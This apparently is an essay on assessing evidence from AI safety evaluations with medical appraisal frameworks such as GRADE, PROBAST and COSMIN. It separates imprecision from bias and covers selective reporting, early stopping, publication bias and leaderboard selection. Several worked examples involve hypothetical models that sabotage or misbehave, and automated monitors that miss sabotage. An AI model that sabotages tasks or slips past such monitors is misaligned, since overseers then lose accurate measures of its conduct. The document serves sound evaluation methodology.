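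An automated monitor that flags sabotage is itself a test of this kind. Suppose it catches 45 of 50 known cases, or 90%, with an exact confidence interval from 78% to 97%. If 200 of 10,000 transcripts contain sabotage, it would miss about 20 of them, with an interval from 7 to 44. If the reviewer had decided beforehand that a very accurate monitor misses fewer than 10 and an accurate one fewer than 30, the interval would cross both thresholds, and lowering the certainty by two levels would be reasonable.

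The same steps work for a misbehaviour rate. A reviewer might call misbehaviour rare below 1% and frequent above 10%. One case in 20 runs gives an exact interval from 0.1% to 25%, which includes both limits. Testing a rate against a fixed limit requires fewer runs than a comparison, because the limit has no sampling error. Distinguishing a true rate of 5% from a limit of 10%, with the same power and significance level as before, takes about 240 runs instead of 870.

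### The case for separate ratings

*Core GRADE 2* treats imprecision as a matter of random error, and the 2011 guideline presents it as a different kind of reason for lowering certainty from the biases that earlier articles in its series covered. The distinction affects many grades, because risk of bias and imprecision are the most common reasons for lowering them, according to *Assessing imprecision in Cochrane systematic reviews*. The case for keeping the number of runs out of a risk-of-bias tool can be set out in four premises:

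1. Pooling independent studies reduces random error but not a bias that the studies share.
2. Whether chance leaves too much doubt therefore depends on all the studies together.
3. It also depends on a decision threshold, which differs between readers.
4. A risk-of-bias tool assesses one result from one study and contains no such threshold.

If these hold, a tool that rates a study lower for having few runs requires a judgment that nobody can make from that study alone.

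The difference under pooling follows from the formula for mean squared error. If *K* studies of *n* runs each share a bias *b*, and σ² is the variance of a single outcome, the pooled estimate has a mean squared error of

σ² / (*K* × *n*) + *b*²

More studies shrink the first term towards zero and leave the second untouched.

Suppose ten teams independently test the same model for a company that would withhold it if its misbehaviour rate were above 10%. The true rate is 5%. Each team does 30 runs on fresh scenarios from the same population, uses an accurate grader, and publishes whatever it finds.

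| Cases of misbehaviour | Teams with this result | Exact 95% interval | Includes 10%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 in 30 | 1 | 0% to 11.6% | Yes |
| 1 in 30 | 4 | 0.1% to 17.2% | Yes |
| 2 in 30 | 4 | 0.8% to 22.1% | Yes |
| 3 in 30 | 1 | 2.1% to 26.5% | Yes |
| All ten teams: 15 in 300 | | 2.8% to 8.1% | No |

No team could have shown on its own that the rate is below 10%, since even zero cases in 30 runs leave 10% possible. The ten studies together rule it out comfortably, so GRADE users would not lower the certainty for imprecision. But if the risk-of-bias tool included a question about the number of runs, and 30 counted as too few, all ten studies would be at high risk of bias under the least-favourable rule. The reviewer would then lower the certainty even though the evidence is unbiased and includes enough runs. Ten more such studies would not help, because each would fail the same question.

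If all ten teams had used a grader that misses half the cases, they would have found seven or eight cases instead of 15. A hundred teams with that grader would report about 75 cases in 3,000, with an interval from 2% to 3% that excludes the true rate. Each of those studies should be marked down for risk of bias, however many there are.

Pooling can reduce bias that the studies do not share. If one team's grader is too strict and another's too lenient, their errors partly cancel. Such errors also make the studies disagree, which GRADE rates in a separate domain called inconsistency. Inconsistency is hard to separate from imprecision because the random-effects model, a common way of pooling, widens the interval when studies disagree. Zeng and colleagues warn against penalising the same disagreement twice.

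Sousa‐Pinto, Bognanni and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling the GRADE Domains of Inconsistency and Imprecision*, tested a way to avoid this on 8,703 analyses from Cochrane reviews. They pooled each analysis twice, once with a random-effects model and once with a fixed-effect model, which assumes that all the studies estimate the same quantity. The fixed-effect interval crossed no decision threshold in 32% of the analyses, compared with only 16% for the random-effects interval. They suggest judging imprecision by the thresholds that the fixed-effect interval crosses, and inconsistency by any others that only the random-effects interval crosses. GRADE's methodologists thus try to avoid the kind of double deduction that a question about run counts would cause.

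*The GRADE Working Group clarifies the construct of certainty of evidence* (Hultcrantz, Rind and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the third premise most clearly. In its example, a drug for heart-attack patients prevents about one death per 100 patients each year. A rich country might fund the drug even if it prevented fewer deaths, and so have high certainty that the benefit is sufficient. A poor country that could save more lives by spending the money elsewhere might require a much larger benefit, and so have low certainty from the same trials. The paper also includes a table of evidence on how long patients should take blood-thinning drugs after receiving a stent. The table has ratings for the other four domains but not for imprecision, because that rating depends on which threshold the reader chooses.

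If a tool's designers added a threshold to the question about runs, the same study would be at high risk of bias for one reader and low risk for another, although nobody had learned anything new about how the evaluators did their work. Each of the ten studies would also still fail when judged on its own.

The argument from pooling is weakest when only one study exists, as is common for AI safety incidents. A risk-of-bias question about the number of runs would then use the same facts as the imprecision rating. Counting the number of runs only under imprecision still stops reviewers from marking the study down twice for having few runs. It also means that when a second team publishes, the reviewer can recalculate the interval and keep the judgement of how the first team conducted its study. COSMIN, a set of tools for assessing health questionnaires, also uses the pooling argument.

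### The dispute over the word "imprecision"

Some people who accept that imprecision differs from bias still criticize how GRADE treats it. Anttila, Persson and colleagues (2016), in *Conclusiveness resolves the conflict between quality of evidence and imprecision in GRADE*, objected that GRADE used "imprecision" for two different things. At the time, GRADE defined high-quality evidence in a systematic review as evidence that makes the reviewer very confident that the true effect lies close to the estimate. How close it lies depends on bias and on the width of the interval. Whether the interval includes zero, or some important value, does not affect closeness, but it could change the rating.

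In a hypothetical example, safety prompt A reduces misbehaviour by 20 percentage points (interval 8 to 32) and prompt B reduces it by 3 points (interval −3 to 9). Both samples meet the optimal information size, and a reduction of 5 points would be important. Under the 2011 rules for reviews, the evidence on A is precise enough because its interval excludes zero. A reviewer would lower the certainty for B because its interval includes both zero and an important benefit. The reviewer would therefore express more confidence that the estimate is close to the truth for A than for B, although A's interval is twice as wide.

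Anttila and colleagues proposed two steps in place of one. The reviewer would first judge accuracy, meaning closeness to the truth, from bias and statistical precision together, and adjust the interval for any known bias. The reviewer would then compare the interval with the values that matter for a decision and call the result conclusive or inconclusive. Engineers similarly state the uncertainty of a measurement before checking it against a tolerance. The proposal combines bias and precision in one judgement but defines and calculates them separately, so it does not support counting a small sample as a bias.

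Holger Schünemann, a founder of the GRADE Working Group, replied in the same volume of the journal with *Interpreting GRADE's levels of certainty or quality of the evidence* (Schünemann, 2016). He treated two criticisms, that GRADE confuses statistical terms and that it should rate imprecision in steps, as perceptions that needed clarifying. His subtitle raises two possible remedies: considering the "review information size", another name for the optimal information size, or putting less emphasis on imprecision.

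A year later the working group changed its definition of certainty. Hultcrantz and her colleagues acknowledged that the old wording suggested confidence in the estimate itself, and that GRADE had never given a coherent basis for rating that. Reviewers now rate how certain they are that the true effect lies on one side of a threshold or within a chosen range.

The new definition explains the ratings of the two prompts. For A, the reviewer rates the claim that the reduction is at least 5 points. The whole interval supports this claim, so its width doesn't lower the rating. For B, where the estimate is below 5 points, the reviewer rates the claim that the reduction is unimportant. The interval reaches 9 points, which leaves that claim in doubt. A wider interval can still receive the better rating, but the rating no longer implies that the estimate is closer to the truth.

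GRADE now rates much of what Anttila and colleagues wanted to call conclusiveness, and their logical objection no longer applies, but their complaint about vocabulary still does. *Core GRADE 2* still says that the width of the interval shows the extent of imprecision, but its users normally lower the certainty only if the interval crosses a threshold. Someone who reads "high certainty" beside prompt A may well think the 20-point figure is reliable, even though the evidence is also compatible with 8 or 32. A reviewer of AI evaluations can prevent this by stating the claim and the threshold next to the grade, and by printing the interval for readers who want the rate itself.

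## Why some risk-of-bias tools ask about sample size

Many tools for appraising medical studies mix imprecision with risk of bias, although GRADE separates them. *Risk of bias assessment tools often addressed items not related to risk of bias* (Siedler, Kawtharany and colleagues, 2025) examined 230 tools that appeared between 1995 and 2023. Of these, 98% covered risk of bias, but 93% also covered something else: 65% had items on the statistical analysis, 64% on the quality of reporting, 41% on indirectness and 38% on imprecision. A quarter of the tools used numerical scores. A study's total score alone doesn't show whether it lost points for a faulty measurement or for a small sample.

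A risk-of-bias tool for AI evaluations that included a question about the number of runs would therefore follow common practice, though that doesn't make the practice sound. Siedler and colleagues found that the tools were not explicit about what their items measured, and concluded that this makes it harder to rate the certainty of evidence. Some developers of newer tools have considered where sample size belongs and reached different answers.

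### COSMIN's exception for results that cannot be pooled

Reviewers use COSMIN's tools to appraise studies of health questionnaires, such as studies of whether patients whose condition is stable get the same score twice. In the original checklist, they rated each requirement as excellent, good, fair or poor, and the lowest rating became the study's overall rating. Mokkink, de Vet and colleagues (2017) report in *COSMIN Risk of Bias checklist for systematic reviews of Patient-Reported Outcome Measures* that users objected that a well-performed study could be rated "poor" only because its sample was small, even though several such studies together might provide good evidence.

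COSMIN's steering committee therefore removed the sample-size requirement from six sections of the checklist, including those on reliability and measurement error. Reviewers now consider the combined sample of all the studies when they grade the evidence. The committee kept the requirement in two sections where researchers typically use methods such as factor analysis, which looks for groups of questions whose answers rise and fall together. Mokkink and colleagues explain that the results of these studies can't be pooled and that the methods need large samples to be reliable. Reviewers may still accept a smaller sample in these two sections if the researchers justify it.

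Neither reason describes a systematic error. If factor analysis of small samples finds three groups of questions in one sample and four in the next, the results vary by chance. The committee made a practical exception by having reviewers judge the sample of each study when they would have no pooled sample to examine later.

### JBI's separate category for statistics

JBI, which develops methods for systematic reviews, includes statistical questions in the same tool as its questions about bias but leaves them out of the judgement of bias. Its revised tool for randomised trials has 13 questions. Ten concern internal validity, such as whether the investigators assigned patients at random. The other three concern "statistical conclusion validity", or whether the statistics support the conclusion. For one of them, reviewers check whether the trial had enough statistical power, which depends partly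 on its size.

JBI doesn't require an overall judgement of risk of bias, but it tells reviewers who make one to leave out the three statistical questions. A small trial can therefore do badly on statistical power and still be at low risk of bias.

A reviewer who follows JBI's rule strictly could leave a real bias out of the overall judgement. One of the three questions the rule excludes is whether the investigators analysed patients in their randomly assigned groups, and investigators who drop patients or move them between groups can bias the result.

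The same could happen with an AI evaluation. Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of runs, and half of the misbehaving runs crash before they finish, while all the others finish. Evaluators who analyse only the finished runs will find misbehaviour in 10 of every 90, or about 11%. This error comes from the analysis, but it is still a bias, and more runs would not remove it.

### Overfitting and the PROBAST question

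PROBAST is a tool for appraising studies of prediction models, which estimate, for example, a patient's risk of a heart attack. Wolff, Moons and colleagues describe the 2019 version in *PROBAST*. It includes a question on whether there were "a reasonable number of participants with the outcome". This question belongs to the analysis domain, and a high risk of bias in any one domain makes the overall risk high.

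There is a good reason to ask this about studies that build a prediction model. A model built from few patients partly fits their accidental features, a problem called overfitting, and so performs better on those patients than it will on others. Suppose researchers fit a linear model of the right form with *p* parameters to *n* patients, and let σ² be the variance in outcomes that no model could predict. The average squared error is then

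on the patients used to build the model: σ²(1 − *p*/*n*)

on new outcomes for patients with the same characteristics: σ²(1 + *p*/*n*)

With ten parameters and 50 patients, the model's apparent error is 0.8σ², but its true error is 1.2σ². With 1,000 patients, the figures are 0.99σ² and 1.01σ². This is bias because the apparent error is too low on average over repeated studies, even though a larger sample reduces the gap. Pooling the results of ten studies of 50 patients each would not help, because they would all tend to understate the error by the same amount.

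If an AI company trained a sabotage monitor on 50 transcripts and reported the monitor's accuracy on the same 50, a reviewer would be right to treat the small sample as a source of bias in that figure.

The updated tool, *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025), separates building a model from testing it. Reviewers rate the *quality* of the building and the *risk of bias* in the testing, and in both parts they answer a question about whether there was evidence that the sample size was reasonable. Experts helped select the questions in three rounds of surveys, and an item normally needed support from at least 80% of them, so the question is unlikely to be in the testing part by oversight.

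Yet the same article warns that bias "must not be confused with imprecision", which it defines as the wide confidence intervals that result from testing a model on a small sample. When researchers test a finished model on new patients, a question about sample size will mainly detect imprecision. Reviewers who use the tool therefore consider imprecision when they judge bias.

Reviewers use the testing questions even when researchers tested a model on the same patients they used to build it, so overfitting could justify part of the overlap. But other questions in the same domain cover that case directly. Reviewers check whether the researchers relied only on such a test, whether data leaked from the building stage into the test, and whether any resampling repeated every step of building the model.

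Evaluators who test a released language model on new scenarios are like researchers who test a finished model on new patients. They don't fit the model to the scenarios, so a small number of runs can't cause overfitting. The best reason for PROBAST's original question therefore doesn't apply to them.

In both versions of PROBAST, answering "no" to one question doesn't automatically put a domain at high risk, but reviewers may let sample size decide the rating. *Methodological quality of radiomic-based prognostic studies in gastric cancer*, a review of models that predict outcomes from medical images, rated 21 of 22 studies at high risk in the analysis domain because they had not reasonably estimated the sample size they needed. That rating may well be right if the studies built and tested their models on the same few patients, but it would confuse imprecision with bias for studies that only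 tested existing models.

Some evidence suggests that PROBAST's overall ratings are useful. Venema (2021) found that, on new data, models at high risk of bias were worse than others at distinguishing patients with the outcome from those without it. The result doesn't show how much sample size contributed, and overfitting could explain part of it. PROBAST also rated 98 of 102 models at high risk, so the rating is little help in choosing between them.

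### The Alberta tool for language-model studies

*The Alberta Quality Assessment Tool* (Ye, 2026) presents a more recent risk-of-bias tool, which is closer to AI evaluations because it covers studies in which people judge a language model's answers, mainly to medical questions. Reviewers rate nine domains, each a possible source of bias, as low, high or unclear risk. For the domain on the model's answers, reviewers describe how many answers the researchers generated for each question and, if the researchers assessed only some, how they chose those.

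This item addresses selection, because researchers who generate several answers and assess only the best one may misrepresent the model's typical performance. Ye considers it prudent to generate several answers to study a model's stability, but the tool sets no minimum. By that reasoning, a study that generated one answer per question and assessed them all should not be marked down on this item, while a study that generated 20 answers and assessed one may have a serious problem.

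In a pilot, four physicians without special training applied the tool to 16 studies, with two physicians independently rating each study. Over all the items they agreed 86.1% of the time. The domain on the model's answers had the lowest agreement, at 68.8%, or 11 of the 16 studies. Ye also reports Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two reviewers would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

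Kappa was 0.70 overall and 0.30 for this domain. Given 68.8% agreement, a kappa of 0.30 implies that the physicians would have agreed on about 55% of the studies, or nine, by chance. They agreed on only about two more than that.

Ye did not test why agreement was low, and described the domain as experimental. The pilot was also small. The physicians agreed on 11 of 16 studies in this domain, which gives an exact 95% interval of 41% to 89%. For question selection, the domain with the highest agreement, they agreed on 15 of 16, with an interval of 70% to almost 100%. The intervals overlap considerably, so a larger trial might find a much smaller gap between the domains.

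Searches of the medical database PubMed and a library of risk-of-bias tools up to September 2025 found no other tool for studies of language models. PubMed would probably not include a tool that AI safety researchers had made for their own use. Reviewers of safety evaluations could borrow questions from the Alberta tool, but Ye cautions that it would need to be adapted and validated for use outside medicine. The tool also covers only human judgements of a model's answers, while many safety evaluations rely on automated graders.

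### Checklists without a certainty rating

One argument for asking about the number of runs is that GRADE's separate rating for imprecision helps only people who use GRADE. Moons and colleagues intend PROBAST+AI for developers, regulators, journal editors and hospital staff as well as systematic reviewers. Many of these users want to judge a single model and will never rate a body of evidence. If an appraisal form for AI evaluations didn't mention the number of runs, they might not notice that a misbehaviour rate of 0% came from only ten runs.

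This is a good reason to put the number of runs on the form, but a low number needn't count as bias. Reviewers using PROBAST+AI already judge risk of bias separately from applicability, which is whether the study matches the question they want to answer. A form for AI evaluations could add a third judgement for precision, next to the confidence interval and the decision threshold.

People who use only a checklist have a greater need for separate judgements of bias and imprecision, because no later stage will distinguish the two. Suppose a company has two evaluations of a model, both marked "high risk of bias", one because it has only ten runs and the other because its grader misses half the misbehaviour. More runs would improve only the first, but the company can't tell from the shared label which one that is.

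### AI results that cannot be pooled

COSMIN's exception suggests another reason to consider the number of runs in each study. Judging it across all studies works only if there will be other studies to combine. In AI research there may often be none that can be combined, because developers withdraw models, and evaluators use different prompts, tools and scoring rules. If nobody repeats a ten-run study, a reviewer gains nothing by waiting for a pooled estimate.

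Studies with different test setups can sometimes still be pooled, and even when they can't, a reviewer can judge imprecision from one study. If a model misbehaves in none of ten runs, the confidence interval for its rate of misbehavior extends to 31%, whether or not anyone makes another run. If the developer withdraws the model, that uncertainty may become permanent, but it is still due to chance.

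The type of result covered by COSMIN's exception is also unusual. A factor analysis groups questions, and no single confidence interval shows how easily that grouping could have come out differently. A misbehaviour rate has such an interval, so a reviewer has less need for a separate rule about sample size.

Some AI results are more like a grouping than a rate. Suppose evaluators rank two models by how often they misbehave, and the true rates are 5% and 10%. With 30 independent runs of each, the safer model will look worse about 16% of the time, and the two will tie another 16% of the time. Readers could not see this uncertainty in a published ranking that left out the underlying rates.

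A reviewer should ask whether the evaluators did enough runs to support their ranking. The answer still belongs under precision, because the safer model would rank higher in most repetitions of the study.

### Intervals that omit the training seed

Reviewers need a correct confidence interval to rate imprecision, but many published intervals leave out the variation between training seeds. Reviewers usually examine how a study was done when they fill in a risk-of-bias tool, so that is a natural place to check for this omission. Supporters of a question about the number of runs could add that an interval based only on variation between prompts will be too narrow in almost every repetition of the study. The reported standard error is then systematically too small, and risk-of-bias tools are meant to detect systematic error.

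Having few runs increases the standard error, but the estimate is unbiased unless someone chose the seeds based on their results. A reviewer can therefore widen the interval and rate the weakness under imprecision.

Asking about the number of runs wouldn't reveal whether an interval omits a source of chance variation. A study with one trained model per method and 10,000 prompts for each would pass any plausible minimum, even if its interval ignored variation between training runs. The reviewer needs to ask whether the interval covers every source of chance variation that the claim generalises over.

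JBI's trial tool has a close equivalent to a question about seeds. When a trial randomises whole groups of people, such as hospital wards, instead of individuals, reviewers check whether the investigators allowed for the similarity between people in the same group. A trained model resembles a ward because all its answers share one training seed. JBI places this check among the statistical questions that don't count towards an overall judgement of bias, and a question about seeds would fit there too.

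### Cut-offs for the number of runs

A question about the number of runs is also appealing because it is easy to answer. A reviewer can find the number in a minute, but may need days of reading transcripts to judge whether a grader is too lenient. To turn the number into a rating, though, the reviewer must also decide how many runs are enough.

Reviewers who use PROBAST have set different minimums for a "reasonable" sample. They compare the number of events, meaning patients who had the outcome, with the number of parameters or variables in the model. *Does poor methodological quality of prediction modeling studies translate to poor model performance?*, a review of models for brain injury, accepted ten or more events per parameter. *Prediction Models for Tinnitus Presence and the Impact of Tinnitus on Daily Life* required more than 20 per variable. If each variable adds one parameter, a model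 with 15 events per parameter would meet the first review's minimum but not the second's.

The formula for overfitting doesn't give a natural cutoff for sample size either, because the gap between apparent and real error shrinks gradually as the sample grows. In the linear model, the apparent and real errors are 0.90σ² and 1.10σ² with ten patients per parameter, and 0.95σ² and 1.05σ² with 20, so doubling the sample halves the gap.

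Setting a single minimum is even harder for AI evaluations, because the number of runs needed depends on the claim. The table applies an invented minimum of 30 runs to five hypothetical studies. Every study except the third uses an accurate grader.

| Study | Claim | At least 30 runs? | Main weakness for this claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run, in which the model attacks | The model can attack | No | None from the number of runs |
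| Ten runs without misbehaviour | The model misbehaves in fewer than 50% of runs | No | None from the number of runs, since the interval ends at 31% |
| 1,000 runs, with a grader that misses half the cases | The measured rate is the model's true rate | Yes | Bias |
| 100 runs, on ten closely related variants of each of ten templates | The rate also holds for similar templates | Yes | Imprecision, which the usual interval understates |
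| 2,000 runs, divided between one model from each of two training methods | One method produces safer models | Yes | Imprecision from the training seeds |

The two studies that fall short of the minimum have enough runs for their claims, while the three that meet it have serious weaknesses. A higher minimum would eventually exclude those three as well, but for having too few runs rather than for their weaknesses, and their teams could respond by adding runs without fixing the weaknesses.

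### Recording run counts without rating them as bias

Reviewers need to record how many runs a study made so that they can judge imprecision, combine the result with later studies and notice unexplained differences between conditions.

A single total isn't enough for these purposes, because 1,000 runs could mean 1,000 items attempted once, ten items attempted 100 times, or 100 items attempted once by each of ten trained models. The form should therefore have separate entries for the number of trained models, items and runs per item, and for any items that share a source.

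COSMIN's committee proposed three checklists to serve a similar variety of purposes, one for designing a study, one for judging its risk of bias and one for reporting it. Mokkink and colleagues suggest that a preferred sample size could be useful in the design checklist, even though the committee removed it from most of the risk-of-bias checklist. An AI evaluator could likewise use a target number of runs to plan a test and estimate its cost. A reviewer of the finished study would rate imprecision using the number of runs the evaluator actually made.

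The risk-of-bias part of the form could then follow the Alberta tool and ask whether the evaluators assessed every run they made and, if not, how they chose among them. An evaluator who made one run and reported it could answer this question satisfactorily, unlike one who made 50 runs and reported only the most alarming.

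## How few runs become bias through selection and stopping

An evaluator who makes 50 runs and reports only the most alarming one biases the reported result. The errors in the individual runs are still random, but they no longer average out over repeated studies, because each study would again report an extreme run. Much the same happens when an evaluator uses the results to decide when to stop testing. In both cases, having few runs makes the bias larger but doesn't cause it.

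### Choosing among batches

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of runs, and an evaluator tests it in five batches of 20. Let *F*(*j*) be the probability that one batch contains at most *j* cases of misbehaviour. All five batches contain at most *j* cases with probability *F*(*j*)⁵, so the average number of cases in the highest batch is

Σ ( 1 − *F*(*j*)⁵ ) = 3.6, summing from *j* = 0 to 19

which is 18% of 20 runs. The lowest batch averages Σ ( 1 − *F*(*j*) )⁵ = 0.6 cases, or 3%.

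The same 100 runs can therefore support opposite conclusions. A developer who wants the model to look safe can publish the batch with the least misbehaviour, which almost half the time contains none, while a researcher who wants attention can publish the batch with the most. Higgins and colleagues describe both motives in medicine, where some investigators favour a drug and report the estimates that make its harms look insignificant, and others report significant harms to get into a prominent journal.

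A confidence interval gives some protection in a single study. If the highest batch has four cases, its exact 95% interval runs from 6% to 44%, which includes the true rate. But if ten teams each publish their highest batch, a reviewer who pools them will find about 36 cases in 200 runs, with a narrower interval of 13% to 24% that excludes the true rate.

The size of the error depends on the number of runs. For batches of *n* runs, the highest of five averages roughly

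*p* + 1.16 × √( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* )

so the bias is proportional to the standard error of one batch. It is about 8 points with batches of 20 and 0.8 points with batches of 2,000.

Selection does less damage to a claim that a model *can* misbehave, since one real act of sabotage among 50 runs is enough to support it. But the most alarming transcript may be a grading mistake, so someone has to read it before publishing it. If a model sabotages one run in 1,000 and an automated grader wrongly flags 1% of the harmless runs, 1,000 runs will produce about one true case and ten false ones.

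### Private tests on a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena is a website where users enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical model converts the votes into a score for each AI model. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined data on 2 million of these comparisons and found that the site let a few companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score of the version they preferred. Between January and March 2025, they counted 27 private versions from Meta, before it released Llama 4, and ten from Google. They found none from academic laboratories.

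To see how much scores could differ by chance alone, the team submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. The 95% intervals extended about 21 points in each direction, which implies a standard error of about 11 points. With errors of that size, the best score among 27 identical copies would be about 22 points above their true score on average.

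A company's private versions usually differ, so part of the gain from choosing the best one is real. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097. The overall gain is unclear because the paper gives inconsistent figures for its simulation. One passage gives a gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions, and another gives about 50 points from testing 20.

Singh and colleagues did not have the final scores of the companies' private versions, so they inferred the selection from the site's rules and the number of versions. Some of the researchers had also submitted their own models to the leaderboard, which they disclose. They still provide good evidence that companies privately tested many versions when the rules allowed it, and that even identical models can end up several places apart.

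However, the votes measure which answers people prefer, and the study does not estimate how often anyone selects among safety results. A developer that tests its own model for misbehaviour has a similar opportunity to select, because it sees the results before deciding what to publish. The study's main remedy, which is to require evaluators to publish every score and bar them from retracting any, would work for safety tests too.

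### Stopping at the first incident

Evaluators can bias a reported rate even if they publish every run. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of runs, and an evaluator keeps testing until the first incident, then reports one divided by the number of runs. The first incident comes on run *n* with probability *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹, so the average reported rate is

Σ *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹ / *n* = −*p* ln(*p*) / (1 − *p*) = 0.158

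or about 16%, three times the true rate. Most of these studies are not that far off. About half stop by run 14, and a study that stops there reports 7%. The average is so high because of the very short studies: one in 20 stops after a single run and reports 100%, which alone contributes 5 points.

Evaluators can correct for this by running the evaluation until the *r*th incident, where *r* is at least 2, and reporting (*r* − 1)/(*N* − 1), where *N* is the total number of runs. That estimate averages exactly 5%.

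A Bayesian statistician would say that the stopping rule doesn't matter. One incident in 14 runs is equally informative about the true rate whether the evaluator planned 14 runs or stopped at the first incident, since both probabilities are proportional to *p*(1 − *p*)¹³. The exact interval, 0.2% to 34%, also contains the interval designed for this stopping rule, 0.2% to 25%. A reader who relies on the exact interval instead of the reported 7% is therefore not misled.

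Ordinary significance tests are less robust to early stopping. Suppose two models are equally safe, and an evaluator compares them after each of five equal batches, stopping as soon as *p* falls below 0.05. The chance of a false positive is then about 14% instead of 5%. The Bayesian defence also works only if the evaluator reports every run up to the stopping point.

### Medical trials stopped early for benefit

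Doctors running a trial often check the results partway through and may stop if the treatment already looks clearly better. *Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects* (Bassler, Briel and colleagues, 2010) compared 91 trials that had stopped early for benefit with 424 that had not, matching them on 63 medical questions. The relative risk in the stopped trials was, on average, 0.71 times the relative risk in the others (95% interval 0.65 to 0.77). If the other trials showed that a drug reduced heart attacks by 20%, the stopped trials would typically show a reduction of 43%.

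The gap was widest in trials with few events. The ratio was 0.37 for stopped trials with fewer than 200 events, 0.65 for 200 to 500, and 0.88 for more than 500. Once the team accounted for the number of events, having a formal stopping rule made no clear difference. Bassler and colleagues concluded that such rules should require a large number of events before anyone considers stopping.

GRADE's methodologists treat early stopping for benefit as a source of bias. *Introducing precision-weighted bias as a performance measure* (Law, Robertson and colleagues, 2026) reports that their 2011 guidance advised reviewers to repeat the analysis without the trials that stopped early, and to trust the repeat analysis more if the results disagreed. *Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025), part of the simplified version of GRADE, still lists early termination for benefit under risk of bias,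 but among the less important items.

None of RoB 2's five domains covers early stopping, and Higgins and colleagues tell reviewers not to add domains. The nearest domain is selection of the reported result, where reviewers consider whether investigators chose a result from several measurements or analyses, for example by reporting only one of several time points.

### The case for pooling every trial

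Law and colleagues argue that early stopping does little harm to a meta-analysis that includes all the trials. In their example, a treatment has no effect. Investigators check each trial's results halfway, stop the trial if the treatment looks beneficial, and otherwise continue it to full size. Half the trials stop, and these overestimate the effect by *B*. The others are *B* too low at the halfway point, but their remaining data are unbiased, so they finish *B*/2 too low.

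The plain average of all the trials is too high by (*B* − *B*/2)/2, or *B*/4. But a meta-analysis gives the full-length trials twice the weight, because they have twice the data, and the errors cancel:

( 1 × *B* + 2 × (−*B*/2) ) / 3 = 0

The 2011 guidance suggested that reviewers try leaving out the stopped trials, but that would leave only the trials whose estimates are *B*/2 too low. Schou, Marschner and Askie object in *Treatment effect estimates for nontruncated trials need adjustment when conducting sensitivity analyses* that GRADE's recommendations don't deal with these trials, which could have stopped but didn't.

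This argument is compatible with the 2010 findings of Bassler and colleagues, who measured how far the results of stopped trials differed from those of other trials on the same question. Law and colleagues ask instead what happens to the pooled estimate. A reader with only one stopped trial still has good reason to expect an overestimate.

The same argument applies to runs. Suppose many teams test the model with the 5% misbehaviour rate, and each stops at the first incident or after 20 runs, whichever comes first. On average, a team makes 12.8 runs and sees 0.64 incidents, a rate of 5%. A reviewer who divides total incidents by total runs therefore gets the right rate. But about 36% of the teams will see no incident. If those teams publish nothing, the remaining teams average one incident in 8.8 runs, and the pooled rate rises to 11%.

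*Reflections on meta-analyses involving trials stopped early for benefit* (Bassler, Montori and colleagues, 2013), which shares several authors with the 2010 comparison, accepts that pooling leaves only a trivial overestimate. It adds that this does not hold if some trials go unpublished or appear late, or if nobody runs another trial after the first one stops. AI evaluators face the last problem when a developer withdraws a model soon after an incident.

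Reviewers also need to choose suitable weights. A meta-analysis usually weights each study by one over its squared standard error, but the standard error of a proportion depends on the observed rate. If two studies of 100 runs find two and eight cases, the first gets almost four times the weight of the second, and the pooled rate is 3.3%, even though the 200 runs contain ten cases, or 5%.

Law and colleagues found the same effect in simulated studies whose size was fixed in advance. At a true rate of 50% the pooled estimate was unbiased, but at 30% it was about 0.15 to 0.17 percentage points too low. Misbehaviour rates are often much closer to zero, where the bias is larger. A reviewer combining studies of the same rate can avoid this bias by dividing the total number of cases by the total number of runs.

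### Results that never appear

Publishing only striking results inflates estimates most in small studies. Suppose a new training method raises a model's misbehaviour rate from 10% to 15%, and many teams compare the two versions. (For simplicity, the claim concerns only these two models, so training seeds don't matter.) If teams publish only statistically significant increases, a small study must overestimate the 5-point difference to be published. The table uses the bell-curve approximation.

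| Runs per model | Studies that find a significant increase | Average increase in those studies |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 11% | 16 points |
| 200 | 33% | 8.6 points |
| 1,000 | 92% | 5.2 points |

With 50 runs per model, the observed difference must reach about 13 points to be significant. If only significant results are published, every published study overstates the effect by a factor of at least two and a half. Each team may have run its test properly and reported it in full. The bias comes from the unpublished studies, and GRADE users rate it as publication bias.

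Guyatt and colleagues classify selective reporting as risk of bias if investigators calculated several results for an outcome and reported the one they liked. If the investigators left the outcome out entirely, or never published the study, it falls under publication bias. By analogy, publishing only the highest-scoring of five batches belongs under risk of bias, while abandoning a whole evaluation because it produced no finding belongs under publication bias.

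Medical reviewers can sometimes establish what is missing from the published literature because regulators keep records. Guyatt and colleagues cite a study of 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration. The agency judged 38 of the trials positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the other 36, 22 were unpublished and 11 were published as though they were positive.

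Without such records, reviewers check whether small studies with unimpressive results are missing. The statistical tests for this need at least ten studies, and a single AI incident will rarely have that many.

### The chance of at least one success

Some statistics are biased at small samples even if nobody selects anything. Safety evaluators often want to know the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, for example when a user keeps repeating a harmful request. If *c* of *n* runs succeed, the obvious estimate is

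naive estimate = 1 − ( 1 − *c*/*n* )ᵏ

Suppose each attempt has a 5% chance of success. The true chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%, but the naive estimate, which puts the success rate observed in 20 runs into the same formula, averages only 34%. Each additional success raises the estimate by less than the one before, so studies with too many successes raise the average by less than studies with too few lower it. With 1,000 runs, the average is only about 0.1 percentage points too low.

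A different formula removes the bias for any *n* of at least *k*:

corrected estimate = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Here C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The formula gives the share of possible groups of *k* runs that contain at least one success. Each group is a fair sample of *k* attempts, so the share is right on average. With one success in 20 runs and *k* = 10, the corrected estimate is 50% and the naive estimate is 40%.

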